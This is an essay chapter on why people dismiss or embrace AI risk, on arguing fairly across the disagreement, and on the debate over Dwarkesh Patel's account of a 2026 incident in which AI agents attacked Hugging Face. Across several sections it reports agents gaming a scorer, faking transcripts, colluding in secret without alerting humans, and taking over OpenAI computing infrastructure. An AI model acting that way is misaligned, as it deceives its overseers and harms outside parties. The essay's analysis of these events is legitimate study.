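People on both sides also try to explain why the other side believes what it does. The concerned often say skeptics are protecting their careers or their peace of mind, and skeptics often say the concerned have joined something like a religion. Some of these explanations are probably true of some people. None of them can show whether advanced AI is dangerous, but a few help in deciding whose claims to trust.

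### Why people might dismiss the danger

Much of the evidence about the causes of dismissal comes from other subjects. The history of tobacco and fossil fuels supports the idea that money encourages doubt, and general psychology supports the idea that people expect tomorrow to resemble today. AI researchers themselves have described the fear of looking foolish. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that some are worried but quiet, though the surveys were not designed to find out why.

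In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares the AI industry with tobacco companies, which told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He argues that people whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on AI will find it very hard to accept that it may be dangerous. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes two tobacco industry tactics that don't require inventing data. The industry publicized independent research that suited it, and it paid for its own research but published only the favorable results. Even in this well-documented case, it is hard to say how much the tactics mattered, because smoking was already part of the culture and the industry also gave money to politicians.

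There is a little direct evidence about AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article that called for more evidence before governments commit to regulation. Five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had cofounded AI companies. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties don't show that money shaped the article, since the other twelve authors had no such undisclosed ties and signed the same text.

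Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has studied how financial interests could turn skepticism about superintelligence into a political tool. He introduced two papers on the subject in *October Newsletter* in 2018. Baum calls skepticism intellectual when it aims at a better understanding and politicized when it aims at something else, such as avoiding regulation. One person can have both aims. He took no side on superintelligence and found nothing like the tobacco industry's campaigns, but he saw hints of politicized skepticism. AI academics remembered that inflated promises had once led to funding cuts, which gave them a reason to play down dramatic predictions. Executives at Facebook and Google's parent company had a reason to keep regulators away. Of 45 projects then trying to build human-level AI, only two dismissed concerns about the risks.

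Baum thought companies would have more reason to politicize skepticism if the technology became very profitable. Revenue has since risen sharply, yet the heads of several leading AI companies have called for slower development, something tobacco companies never did for cigarettes. The comparison fits better where a company denies the danger, as Nvidia's chief executive does. In a second paper, Baum recommends stopping misinformation about superintelligence before it spreads, because it is hard to correct afterward. That is good advice for factual errors, such as a misquoted survey, but it is harder to apply to forecasts because nobody yet knows who is misinformed.

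Researchers who worked on AI risk before 2023 describe a different pressure, the fear of looking weird. One who was writing a paper on AI and human survival in 2018 recalls that this fear made it very hard to get academics to acknowledge the risk at all. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe." These accounts are good evidence of what people were willing to say in public, but weaker evidence that embarrassment changed what anyone believed. Pride can also make it harder to change position later. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a longtime skeptic of AI safety mentions not wanting to take the "ego hit" of having been wrong.

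The association with science fiction may make the idea more embarrassing. Noema opens its case against the warnings by calling superintelligent AI that threatens extinction "a well-known Hollywood plotline." But films could also help the warnings by making a strange idea familiar. The skeptic who mentioned the ego hit suspects that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* did at least as much as safety researchers to spread it. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to give people the same argument with and without a film reference.

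Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety, both emphasize that it is comforting to assume life will go on as before. Ivanov lived in Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He remembers that although troops had gathered around the country, the only people he knew who expected a war were those he thought of as weirdos. A few days before the invasion he accepted that it might happen, and he was still shocked when it did. Meindertsma adds that people resist an idea more strongly when it would oblige them to act, especially if they feel powerless.

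Psychologists have found related tendencies in many experiments, such as the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their own chance of success. But those experiments weren't about AI, and they can't show how much such a tendency influences any particular skeptic's view. The assumption that things will continue as they are is also usually right. Many threatened wars never happen, and someone who predicted war at every threat would be wrong more often than Ivanov's friends. Meindertsma notes how varied skeptics' arguments are and treats several as ways of coping. A simpler explanation for the variety is that the case for existential risk has several steps, and honest people can reject different ones.

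Worried researchers may also keep quiet because everyone else does. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view, hear nobody express it, and conclude that they are nearly alone. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* raises the possibility that this happens in AI. Answers to one survey question suggested that half of machine-learning researchers put the chance that their work ends in existential catastrophe at 10% or more. If they really do, their public conversation seems "wildly out of step" with their views. A commenter prefers the explanation that many scientists are waiting for direct evidence and don't treat a number they give in a survey as a belief to act on.

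A survey could help separate these explanations by asking researchers how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are. If pluralistic ignorance is common, most should underestimate their colleagues' worry. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's worry.

Until someone runs such a survey, silence shouldn't count as much evidence that researchers aren't worried. Suppose ten researchers in a department are worried, and each has a 5% chance of saying so publicly in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so a newcomer who hears nothing learns very little. If each had a 50% chance of speaking up, the chance that all ten stay silent would be only about 0.1%, and a newcomer who heard nothing could be almost sure that the department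 didn't have ten worried researchers.

### Keeping a claim outside science

A field can also discourage an idea by treating it as someone else's business. Scientists do boundary work when they describe science in a way that marks some claims or people as outside it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, gives the example of the Victorian scientist John Tyndall. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observation when he competed with the church for authority. In the 1870s he encouraged an experiment, never carried out, in which the whole country would pray for the patients of one hospital so that people could compare death rates before and after. But he presented science as theoretical when he competed for credit with engineers, who had invented steam engines without much help from universities.

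Gieryn concludes that scientists choose the description of science that best supports their claim to authority or resources. They can do this sincerely, and they may be right about what they exclude from science.

AI researchers did boundary work on the danger from advanced AI in 2009. The year before, the president of their main American association, the AAAI, had convened a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. The panel's task included addressing "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future (AAAI, *Report from the Panel Chairs*). Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the experts were skeptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. One group of panelists suggested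 telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and the promise of AI.

The contrast between experts and science-fiction authors is misleading about where the worry came from. Horvitz and Selman name Isaac Asimov and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but not the mathematicians Turing, Wiener and Good. They also say scientists should share the reasons for their "overall comfort", but offer only the remark that progress had been graceful and, to many researchers, somewhat disappointing.

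Besides defending the field, the panel wanted research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The panel also warned that malicious software might one day learn and reason about its targets. Not every panelist shared the report's reassuring view. David McAllester, one of the panelists, later wrote in an email that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an AI chain reaction in the next few decades shouldn't be dismissed. Someone who had read only the report couldn't have known he disagreed, and pluralistic ignorance can start this way.

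Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Eric Horvitz, later recalled in a talk (*Intelligence Explosion*) that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist. He said many researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. By this account, new evidence changed the field's mood. But if the panel discounted the earlier warnings partly because they came from outsiders, that part of its response was dismissal.

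Marc Andreessen argues, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, that untestable claims are religious speculation and not science, and that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is untestable. Philosophers have long tried to find a rule that separates science from everything else, but Gieryn, in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, finds no stable criteria that do so absolutely. It is still reasonable to ask for a test, and parts of the case for worry allow one, such as Ajeya Cotra's prediction for February 2027.

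Andreessen also finds it contradictory to imagine a machine capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that it follows a rule blindly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to defeat a nonexistent check show, on a smaller scale, that a highly capable system can pursue a pointless goal.

### Two catalogues of skepticism

People who worry about AI do boundary work too. Yampolskiy lists 35 objections to worrying about AI and sorts them into six groups, such as technical objections and objections about priorities. He also argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts on the risk, just as someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. This is fair, but it applies equally to safety researchers who predict how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous AI.

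His definition of denial is more problematic. He defines it as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk," but the consensus he describes is mainly that of the AI safety community. People usually join that community because they are worried, so most members would agree about the danger whether or not it was real. He counts the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried among the "biased objections," although his own definition also appeals to expert opinion.

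Yampolskiy is more careful elsewhere. He calls skeptics smart and ethical, and thinks "skepticism" reasonably describes doubts about future superintelligence, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He also collects insults that critics have aimed at the concerned, including "crypto-religious," "paranoid" and "AI weenies." They show that some critics dismiss the warnings, but not what share of critics do.

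In a later survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) categorize objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved," so every objection they include is counted as a mistake. They promise to reveal critics' motivations, then write that they can't in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive, and this second statement is better supported.

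Both catalogues side with people who worry about AI, so they are poor guides to the strength of the objections and more useful as collections of objections and replies. For example, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety measures for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI already acts in the world, so researchers have something to work on. That answer has become stronger since 2023, because companies now run AI agents that can pursue a goal for days.

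### The same questions about the concerned

Salaries and colleagues may lead people to believe in a danger as well as to dismiss one. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the AI safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions to see how the community sustains itself. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums and, hoping to reduce the danger, takes a job building language models. The student then realizes that the same community is increasingly shaping how companies and policymakers think about AI.

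Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of the community's organizations and projects, until his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. The fund had estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if human-level AI arrived by 2070, and had offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%.

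A closed-minded group probably wouldn't offer money for proof that it was wrong. But critics still had to persuade the people whose assumptions they questioned, and could lose because those people missed the point.

The community also depends heavily on trust and reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues to warn that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence but could also lead its members to think alike. It proposes that safety researchers publish their materials so outsiders can check their claims.

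Efforts to protect trust can unintentionally narrow the range of views in a community. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash was angry that three people from one organization that forecasts or tests AI had gone to a startup, and called such moves "incredibly damaging to trust within the community." The post says these organizations need staff with different views to counter bias, but should also be more careful about whom they hire. An organization that followed the second piece of advice might end up rejecting anyone who wasn't very worried about AI.

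Funding also ties the community together. Transformer reports that since January 2024 the funder Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's own main backer, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI." METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and of frontier developers. These ties matter for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident because Cotra has worked for both METR and Coefficient Giving. Her work history is no reason to think she misquoted the transcripts, but her impression of how close the incident came to an AI takeover would be more convincing if someone from outside this network had read the same transcripts and agreed.

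People inside and near the field have raised similar concerns. Transformer quotes a paper warning that research on scheming AI (AI that secretly works against its overseers) could repeat the errors ape-language researchers made 50 years ago. Much of the work comes from a small, overlapping group who already expect dangerous AI soon, so they may read too much into what a model does. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises the concern that people leave reading groups believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments.

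Every science has grants, jargon and friendships. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, including researchers who focus on AI's present harms, so their work can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

Critics often compare the community to a religion. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics regarded it with the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to "recruit you to their religion." O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the early work of Yudkowsky and other writers read like medieval theology, brilliant but cut off from how AI was developing. That is a serious complaint about method, though O'Sullivan accepts that the work clarified questions that later proved useful. The comparison with theology adds little to the complaint, because a movement can have a founder, converts and prophecies and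 still be right about something outsiders can check, such as AI agents breaking out of a test.

Status is a more specific explanation. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, an insider says that AI safety can feel like a "cutthroat tournament" for grants, jobs and even rooms in shared houses, and thinks that claims about how little time is left work mainly as "a kind of psychological pressure." Someone competing for these things could gain by sounding alarmed. Status may explain why some people joined the field recently, since applications to MATS, a leading training program, have grown about twentyfold in three years. It doesn't explain why people joined when most academics thought the field was fringe, or why Hinton became worried at 75, after winning computing's highest prize.

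Temperament and habit may also matter. Meindertsma and Ivanov, who call themselves doomers, admit that doomers also have delusions and unhealthy ways of coping, and that they find these harder to see than their opponents'. Ivanov describes himself as somewhat anxious and says that working on AI safety is "a lot of fun." When poor health kept him from working for a couple of months, he noticed he thought about the danger less.

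The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the best-known argument that ideology explains the concern. In a 2024 paper they group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, which aims to improve people through technology, effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They argue that these movements descend from 20th-century eugenics and drive both the race to build human-level AI and much of the talk about its dangers. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise says enthusiasts and "fearmongering" both support a vision of AI with supreme abilities. RAI UK says the language of existential risk grew out of a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology."

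One reply is that the worry has other sources. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), answering the writer Ted Chiang, points out that Bostrom was at Oxford and Yudkowsky probably in Chicago when they developed the theory. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Wiener's warning, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, is older still. This is a good reply to a claim about where the worry began, but a weaker one to Gebru and Torres, because a movement can adopt an old idea and spread it for its own reasons.

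A bigger problem is that, by their account, the same ideology produces both people who race to build advanced AI and people who want to stop it. That ideology therefore can't explain why the two groups disagree. One obvious possibility is that they have reached different conclusions about whether anyone could control advanced AI.

### Explaining a belief and judging it

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, that doesn't make AI any safer. Judging a claim true or false merely by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, and they would be just as right to accept it if Kekulé had made up the daydream.

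In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor proposed the symmetry principle, that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Otherwise people tend to assume that their own side followed the evidence, and look for hidden causes only on the other side. O'Sullivan writes that talk of superintelligence spreads because a rich movement gave it money and access to power. Yampolskiy explains skepticism partly by salaries and by people's need to think well of themselves. Each would explain the dispute better if he also considered how money and self-regard affect his own side.

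Psychological and social explanations should also be applied evenly to people who change their minds. Bengio thinks his good opinion of himself once kept him from facing the danger, so it makes sense to ask whether his reputation for taking it seriously now keeps him worried. Anyone who explains the calm of 2009 by distrust of outsiders should also look for social pressures behind the alarm of 2014.

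The principle doesn't imply that both sides are equally right. Smoking would still cause cancer even if a historian showed that doctors came to believe it partly because their teachers and colleagues did.

The causes of a person's view matter more when they ask others to take their word for something, because the causes affect how reliable their word is as evidence. Outsiders can't examine a company's unreleased models, so they have to rely on what its staff report and need to know what the company filters out. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

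Readers can sometimes correct for such a filter. Suppose a company has ten reassuring results and ten alarming ones, and publishes nine of the reassuring results but only three of the alarming ones. A reader who counts the papers will think reassuring results are three times as common. Counting each alarming paper three times would correct this. A nonprofit with worried donors might filter in the opposite direction, and its readers would then have to give extra weight to its reassuring results.

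A claim of bias is useful only if it specifies how the bias would change what people observe. "Skeptics are in denial" usually doesn't, because the accuser can count any reply as more denial, much as the witch-hunters in Friedrich Spee's account took both fear and calm as signs of guilt. "They only believe it because their friends do" is better, because we can check what a person believed before meeting those friends.

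### Labels and camps

Labels encourage people to apply these explanations to a whole group without checking them. "Doomer" can mean someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, someone who wants AI development to stop, or a gloomy person. Meindertsma and Ivanov call themselves doomers, but others use the word as an insult. "Accelerationist" usually means someone who wants AI to develop faster, regardless of how dangerous they think it is. "Denier," which Yampolskiy has applied to AI risk since 2015, implies that the evidence is settled, which skeptics dispute.

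The labels also combine a forecast with an attitude to it. Meindertsma cites Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who expects AI to become the dominant form of life and thinks this would be good. A doomer could share Sutton's forecast and find it horrifying. Gary Marcus wants stronger regulation although he isn't worried about extinction by 2030, and Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit although he fears a loss of control soon. Calling Marcus an accelerationist and Christiano a doomer would hide what each wants to do.

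Even the name of a research field can divide people. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a study of biased hiring software is AI safety research. They argue that the definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organizations think and talk about their field.

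In an analysis of more than 6,000 papers, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics were connected mostly within their own fields, with only fragile links between the two. Someone who studies hiring software might therefore never read about the agents that tried to fool OpenAI's scorer, even though hiring software that copies a company's past prejudices can also score well without doing what people wanted.

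## Rules for arguing fairly across the disagreement

Suppose two AI researchers have read the same papers and the same reports on the Hugging Face incident. One puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1%, and the other at 30%. They respect each other's judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether either researcher should revise their estimate after hearing the other's, and the answer affects what the two should try to do when they talk.

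### When an equally informed person disagrees

Your epistemic peer on a question is someone as well placed as you are to judge it. The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga argue that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Christensen's best-known example, in which two friends work out in their heads how to split a restaurant bill. They have been equally reliable at this in the past, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should now consider $45 about as likely as $43.

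The first friend can discount the second's answer for an independent reason, such as that she has had too much wine, but not on the grounds that the right answer is $43, since that is what they disagree about. Similarly, the researcher who arrived at 30% can give a colleague's estimate less weight because the colleague skipped the agents' transcripts, but not just because the estimate is 1%.

Elga supports this view with an example about horse races. You and a friend watch many close finishes, and whenever you disagree about the winner, you are 70% sure you were right. After enough disagreements, you would conclude that you are the better judge, although neither of you had ever checked a result. Elga thinks that is absurd, so he concludes that you should have been only 50% sure each time.

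If the two researchers average their probabilities, both end up at 15.5%. The skeptic has to make a much larger change, because the skeptic's odds rise about eighteenfold while the other researcher's fall by a factor of about 2.3. If they changed their odds by the same factor instead, they would meet at about 6%. Elga doesn't think equal weight always means taking a simple average, and in this case the simple average gives a probability more than twice as high as the other method.

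Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view. In an earlier argument described in the encyclopedia, he says that a peer's belief is a product of evidence you already have, so counting the belief too would count that evidence twice. On this view, how far each person should move depends on who read the evidence correctly. If it supports 1%, the skeptic can stay there and the colleague should lower their estimate. This advice is hard to follow because each researcher thinks they read the evidence correctly.

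Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, adds that two people can sometimes hold different views and both be reasonable. Suppose you are 70% confident of something, a peer with the same evidence is slightly less confident, and each of you considers the other's number reasonable. It is hard to see why either of you would have to change your number. A defender of the equal weight view can reply that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, but Kelly finds that too strict. But his example involves only a slight difference. The odds at 30% are about 42 times the odds at 1%, and the same evidence would have to support a very wide range of confidence levels for both to be reasonable.

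Equal weight also seems to require people to give up their opinions on every controversial subject. Elga's answer, as McGlynn (2007) explains, is that people in messy real disputes rarely count their opponents as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already doubts the other's judgment on the subject. The same is true of AI, where our two researchers probably also disagree about how fast technology changes the world and whether to trust an argument with many steps.

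This answer makes it easy to dismiss anyone who disagrees with you, so it needs a check. Each researcher can ask what chance they would have given, before hearing the other's number, of being the one who is wrong if the two disagreed. Suppose each says 20%. If each then gives the other's number a 20% weight, the skeptic moves from 1% to about 7% and the other researcher from 30% to about 24%. They remain far apart because both consider themselves the better judge, and at least one of them is mistaken about that. Each should therefore give the other an independent reason for the 20%, such as a better record of forecasting AI progress.

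Private evidence, such as experience with a company's unreleased models, could be a reason to stand firm when someone disagrees with you. But someone outside the company may know things its staff don't, such as how slowly hospitals adopt software. Private evidence justifies standing firm only if you have some reason to think it is better than the evidence you lack.

### Restating the other side's view

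Both philosophical answers assume that people know what they disagree about, and in arguments about AI they often don't. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives four steps for criticizing someone fairly, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

1. Restate the other person's view so well that they wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that most people would dispute.
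3. Say what you have learned from them.
4. Only then, criticize.

The first step, restating the other side's view in terms they would accept, is harder than it sounds. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. A worried reader might restate this as "AI progress is about to stall." Some of their own supporters seemed to read it that way too after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject that reading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because people and institutions take a long time to put a technology to use. A restatement they would accept has to include that delay.

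The worried reader could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities. For the third step, the reader could follow the example of Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 forecast what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his social ones mostly wrong, and they report that he agreed about the social ones in a podcast discussion with one of them. After that, the reader could object that a system able to do a whole job might spread much faster than electricity did.

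Steelmanning means answering the best version of an argument even if nobody has made it. The reader who called the Hugging Face incident "basically a marketing pitch" had a weak argument, since outsiders confirmed the attack. A stronger version, which deserves an answer, is that OpenAI chose what outsiders could investigate, so the public may overestimate what its models can do without help from careless engineers.

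But someone who tries to improve an argument can turn it into one its holder rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. That would be a reasonable reply to a prediction about human brains, but Narayanan and Kapoor meant people equipped with training, data and software, and they had written a section explaining that biology doesn't set the limit. They read the reply several times and still couldn't tell where they and Alexander disagreed. Asking them one question first might have prevented this, which is why steelmanning works best after the first of Rapoport's steps.

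The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter check in 2011, the ideological Turing test. It adapts Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell it from a person. You pass Caplan's version if judges can't tell you from someone who really holds the opposing view. A skeptic and a worried researcher could each write a page, in the other's voice, on what the Hugging Face incident shows. Judges would try to tell each page from a genuine one. The test needs a fair number of judges, because if ten people guess at random between two pages, seven or more of them will be right about 17% of the time.

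There is little direct evidence that these rules improve arguments about AI. The closest test is the adversarial collaboration of 2023, whose participants understood each other's arguments well but hardly changed their forecasts. So restating a view correctly probably won't lead people to agree by itself. It can still prevent exchanges like the one about forecasting, in which neither side learns what the other thinks.

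### Looking for a double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in California that teaches reasoning, developed a method for finding what a disagreement depends on. Two people first state a claim they disagree about. Each then lists their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their mind about the claim if they turned out to be wrong. If one belief is a crux for both and they disagree about it, they have found a double crux. They then argue about that belief instead of the original claim, and ideally agree on how to test it.

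Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as a crux of the disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mention it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why. They think the main obstacles to powerful AI are outside the system, in the slow work of testing and using it in the real world, and a system can't remove those obstacles by improving its own design. Recursive self-improvement therefore doesn't quite work as a crux, because they could accept that AI will soon improve itself and still reject superintelligence.

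The two sides would do better to ask whether a self-improving system could get past those outside obstacles quickly. Alexander's side would worry less if it couldn't, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider their view if it could. Both sides could study a field where AI already does most of the technical work, and measure whether useful products arrive faster or whether testing, regulation and customers still delay them. That evidence would take years to collect and they could dispute what it means, but they would be arguing about the same question.

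Narayanan and Kapoor, who had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over about a year, report that these work better for them than written replies. Talking live let each side clear up confusion immediately. Because participants could edit the conversation before publication, they also felt freer to ask stupid questions. This is only their impression, but they have tried both methods with the same opponents.

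### What two opposing camps agreed on

In July 2025 people from both camps attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. The resulting essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared that November and lists 11 points of agreement between the two *Normal Technology* authors and three people behind *AI 2027*.

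Many of the agreements depend on what they call strong AGI, systems that can do almost everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists five subjects on which they agreed about one question and left a related one open.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | If people build and deploy it within a decade, life won't be normal | Whether that is likely |
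| Benchmarks | AI may soon match experts on most existing tests | How much that says about doing real jobs |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people need other defenses too | Whether those defenses would hold against superhuman AI |
| Self-improvement | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion |
| Critical systems | Current AI shouldn't control them on its own | Whether people could ever safely hand over such control |

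They also agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that governments need more technical experts. These policies are the most useful part of the essay because they make sense both to someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and to someone who doesn't expect it at all, so a legislator can act on them without first deciding who is right.

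Several features of the process helped. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who belonged to neither camp, brought the group together and wrote the first draft from conversations with the others. The group then rewrote it until everyone accepted it, which is close to Rapoport's first step. They defined the term that had caused the most confusion. They also used conditional statements, so they could agree about what strong AGI would do without all accepting that it was coming. Footnotes recorded remaining doubts, such as the three *AI 2027* authors' view that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

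The essay's 11 agreements left the larger disputes unresolved. Some of the agreements are only about what is possible, and it is easy to accept that something might happen. The agreement about strong AGI follows almost directly from the definition. The remaining disputes included several of the six that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had raised against Narayanan and Kapoor, such as whether people can control AI safely without solving alignment. The three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

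Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast accurate. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to "independently discover new science." By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the forecast failed for mathematics more than two years early, though how independently the systems worked is debatable. Both camps also thought that AI wouldn't operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept up their projects for days. Both sides now have a reason to look for a shared assumption behind these forecasts.

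### The quarrel over AI "civilizations"

At the end of August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the Hugging Face incident that millions of people could follow without reading two long technical reports. Patel described three secret "civilizations" of agents, each rising from the ashes of the last. He compared one agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He also wrote that agents became "giddy with excitement" and that some died for the others.

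The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading. Marcus (2026) reprinted most of Seth's criticism and endorsed it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth wrote that agents don't experience time or anything else, and can't die because they were never alive. He argued that the account's wording matters because it distracts people from OpenAI's weak containment, can lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. The economist Christian Catalini made a complaint similar to Seth's point about containment, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He thought the incident happened because AI companies are in a race that rewards them for neglecting security.

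Patel answered that people can call the agents programs if they prefer, but that these programs took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He asked critics whether smarter models with similar incentives might manipulate the training of their successors. This is a good crux because the answer doesn't depend on whether agents have feelings, so someone could agree with Seth about consciousness and still agree with Patel about the danger.

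Seth and Marcus did not dispute the main events. Hundreds of agents joined the attack, and none tried to alert a human. The table compares some of Patel's phrases with what the investigators found.

| Patel's phrase | What the records show | What the phrase adds |
|---|---|---|
| "civilizations" | Agents shared a message board, assigned one another work and used signals such as HOLD and STOP | A culture and a history |
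| "giddy with excitement" | Agents' reasoning included lines such as "OH MY GOD!" | A feeling |
| "died trying" | Some agents' runs crashed or ended during risky experiments | A life to lose |
| "brave comrades" | Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for others | Courage and loyalty |

The middle column is strange enough without the third column. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the image of a civilization was compelling because people could understand it, but adds that ancient civilizations are best known for conquest. The image can therefore lead a reader to believe that the agents wanted to conquer something, though nobody found that they did.

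The disputes about facts received much less attention. Patel wrote that the agents might have copied their own weights, the numbers that make up a model, out of OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher replied that the machines the agents took over were separate from those with access to the weights. Patel also wrote that he had seen no evidence that open-source models helped Hugging Face much in defending itself during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said the models had helped close back doors that surviving agents were still using. Patel added both replies to his account, though he stood by his original paragraph about the defense. A reader learns more about the danger from these replies than from the argument over "giddy".

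Seth's criticism is stronger against words for feelings than against words for plans. He also objected to saying that agents "assumed" things or tried to "figure out" the scorer, and wrote that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope." But nobody wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents wrote down a theory of how the scorer worked, and when they believed the scorer would read their transcripts, they looked for ways to fake them. Saying that the agents "assumed" something explains this behavior, which nobody would expect from the comparison with water.

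Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that we can better predict what agents will do if we treat them as humanlike. Ajeya Cotra gave part of the reason on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that agents learn ideas such as sacrifice from human writing and that further training teaches them to pursue goals creatively. She thinks it would be silly to avoid talking about their motives, but also that their drives are alien in many ways.

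Patel's own mistakes show how comparing AI agents to people can fail. Before the reports came out, he doubted that agents would commit crimes over a test score, or that a large group could keep a conspiracy going without one of them telling a human. Those expectations are sensible for people, but they were wrong about copies of a few models that had trained on similar tasks and, according to OpenAI, had sometimes scored better by breaking out of their environments. Anyone who uses a human comparison should therefore say which part of it applies to AI.

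Even the investigators' evidence may favor the agents' version of events. Rao, in an essay written with help from AI, notes that the investigators used other AI agents to analyze the huge number of transcripts, and that they warned that these analysts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. Phrases such as "the collective" could pass from the agents to the analysis and then to a popular article without anyone deciding that they were accurate.

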